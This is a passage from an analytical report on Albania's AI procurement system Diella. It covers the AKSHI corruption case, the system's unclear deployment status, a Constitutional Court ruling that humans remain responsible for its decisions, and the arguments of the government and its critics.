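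- Karçanaj, now the former director, is no longer reported to be under house arrest but must report to prosecutors (Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*).
- Her deputy left house arrest on 24 March 2026, according to Radio Nacional's *E akuzuar si pjesë e grupit kriminal në AKSHI, Mirlinda Karcanaj del*.
- French authorities arrested one of the two alleged leaders on 24 July, after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant. A French court kept him in custody pending extradition (JavaNews' *SPAK del me njoftim zyrtar për arrestimin e Ermal Beqirit në Francë* (2026)), and Albania has since sent a formal request for him.
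- Albanian police arrested the other in the coastal city of Durrës on 26 August.

A court also approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, though an appeals court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested.

No misuse of Diella is known, but this is little evidence of how well it would resist misuse, because it may not have handled any tenders yet. The investigation matters because an agency that runs the system could alter its data or records without any of the experts noticing. An acquittal would not entirely remove this problem, because AKSHI buys technology through its own tenders, some classified as state secrets. It would therefore be running a system meant to supervise purchases like its own.

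### Whether Diella handles tenders yet

In October 2025, the German broadcaster DW found that Diella was still greeting portal users with simple answers. In February 2026, an IT expert told DW there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

Almost a year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. El País reports that the director of Albania's Public Procurement Agency told BIRN the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications.

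The government's later statements mostly support BIRN's account. Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj set a target of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. The undated announcement marks the signing of a six-month support agreement with UNOPS, the United Nations' procurement agency. In a November 2026 speech, Rama said UNOPS's support was under way, so the target is probably autumn 2027. He also said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system.

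Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which he said would "soon appear" and focus on particular procurement processes (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

Diella was probably not evaluating real tenders in November 2026, fourteen months after Rama presented it as a minister, though the government may have tested it privately. In a ruling published that month, Albania's Constitutional Court described Diella as a tool for processing data in public tenders. But the court was deciding whether the decrees were valid, not checking how ministries bought things, so its description is better evidence of the system's purpose than of its use.

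### Who answers for its decisions

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees about Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama responsibilities that neither the constitution nor any law provided for.

The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Much of its reasoning was procedural. The court held that the decrees addressed one person, the prime minister, and set no general rules, so it could not review them in the way the members had asked. It also held that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

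The court ruled that Diella is a program with no legal personality and that the decrees did not make it a member of the cabinet. The constitution's rules on who may become a minister therefore do not apply to it, and the government won the case on that ground.

The court added that technology cannot create, transfer or replace a public power. The official or body with the legal power to act remains responsible for anything done with an AI system, 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports. The court also called for a clear legal framework and human oversight, and said institutions must be able to suspend a system if someone might be manipulating its data.

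This rules out blaming Diella but doesn't identify which person is to blame. Suppose AKSHI loads faulty prices into the system, Diella proposes a limit that is too high, an expert approves it and a ministry signs the contract. Under the court's principle, whoever has the legal power to set the limit is responsible for it. But that official may have had no way to see the faulty prices, which AKSHI supplied, and the prime minister is responsible for how the system functions. Without a rule that divides these duties, the expert who approved the limit is the easiest to blame and could become the moral crumple zone described earlier. El País reports that the government never named a particular person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

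### The government's case

Rama argues that the new process will be faster and cheaper for businesses and open to inspection. If Diella collects a firm's records directly from public registers, the firm has fewer reasons to deal with officials who might ask for a bribe. In November, Rama responded to the criticism that nobody could see inside the system by saying that a losing bidder who doubted a result could follow the process and check every page by hand.

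He also argues that Albania's procurement is better than its reputation. By his figures, tenders without competition fell from 31% of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the last full year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union.

These figures are relevant, but they cannot show that the competition was real. If a favoured firm persuades two others to submit bids that are meant to lose, the tender counts as having three bidders, so the fraud lowers the single-bid rate. Prosecutors allege sham participation of this kind at AKSHI.

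Reducing contact has a similar limit. It could stop a clerk from demanding money for a certificate, but it would do less about the scheme alleged at AKSHI, in which prosecutors say senior officials favoured companies linked to two businessmen. People who know each other outside the office can meet without any official business.

The strongest proposal is to let losing bidders inspect the process, because losing bidders have the motive and the technical knowledge to find a fault. But they have to feel safe to complain. If the allegations about threats are true, AKSHI's competitors had already found things to complain about, and the group forced them to withdraw. An auditor who can open a file without a complaint would be harder to stop this way.

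### The critics' case

OCCRP found that it was still unclear how the algorithm would receive, process and evaluate information. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital transformation, told OCCRP that even the most advanced AI depends on the people who build it, supply its data and verify its results. He asked who would control the data and guarantee its integrity. Bojan Perkov of the SHARE Foundation, a digital-rights group, said that no "magic technology" could eliminate corruption. The EU Institute for Security Studies, also cited by OCCRP, warned that Diella could make government more opaque without clear controls and traceable decisions.

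Curraj's point is the most useful of these because officials can act on it, for example by letting a body outside AKSHI keep a copy of the data. Perkov's objection is weaker against the current plan than against Rama's original promise. A system could fall far short of "100% free of corruption" and still prevent some fraud.

The lack of rules on overrides is harder to excuse. The government says that officials will decide and that the system will make tenders clean. Without rules, outsiders cannot judge how much clean tenders would depend on those officials' honesty. The government still has time to write the rules if the system is not due until 2027.

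### Documents that would settle the dispute

Most of the open questions concern facts that the government or the courts could put on record:

- A dated list of any tenders that Diella has processed would show whether it is in use, and at which stages.
- The technical specifications mentioned to BIRN would show what the system is supposed to do and which data it relies on.
- A regulation naming the official who approves each stage, and the grounds on which that official may change the output, would answer most of the questions about overrides and responsibility.
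- A sample record of one tender would test the promise that decisions are auditable. It should contain the system's draft, the official's version and the reason for each difference.
- AKSHI's operating rules would show who can edit the data, the price formula and the records, and whether any outside body would notice.

A final judgment in the AKSHI case would settle the criminal allegations and could also provide a way to test Diella. If a court found that particular tenders had been rigged, independent researchers could run the system on the original files, mixed with files from honest tenders, and count how many of each it flagged. The test would not cover methods such as threatening a competitor, which leave no trace in a bid.
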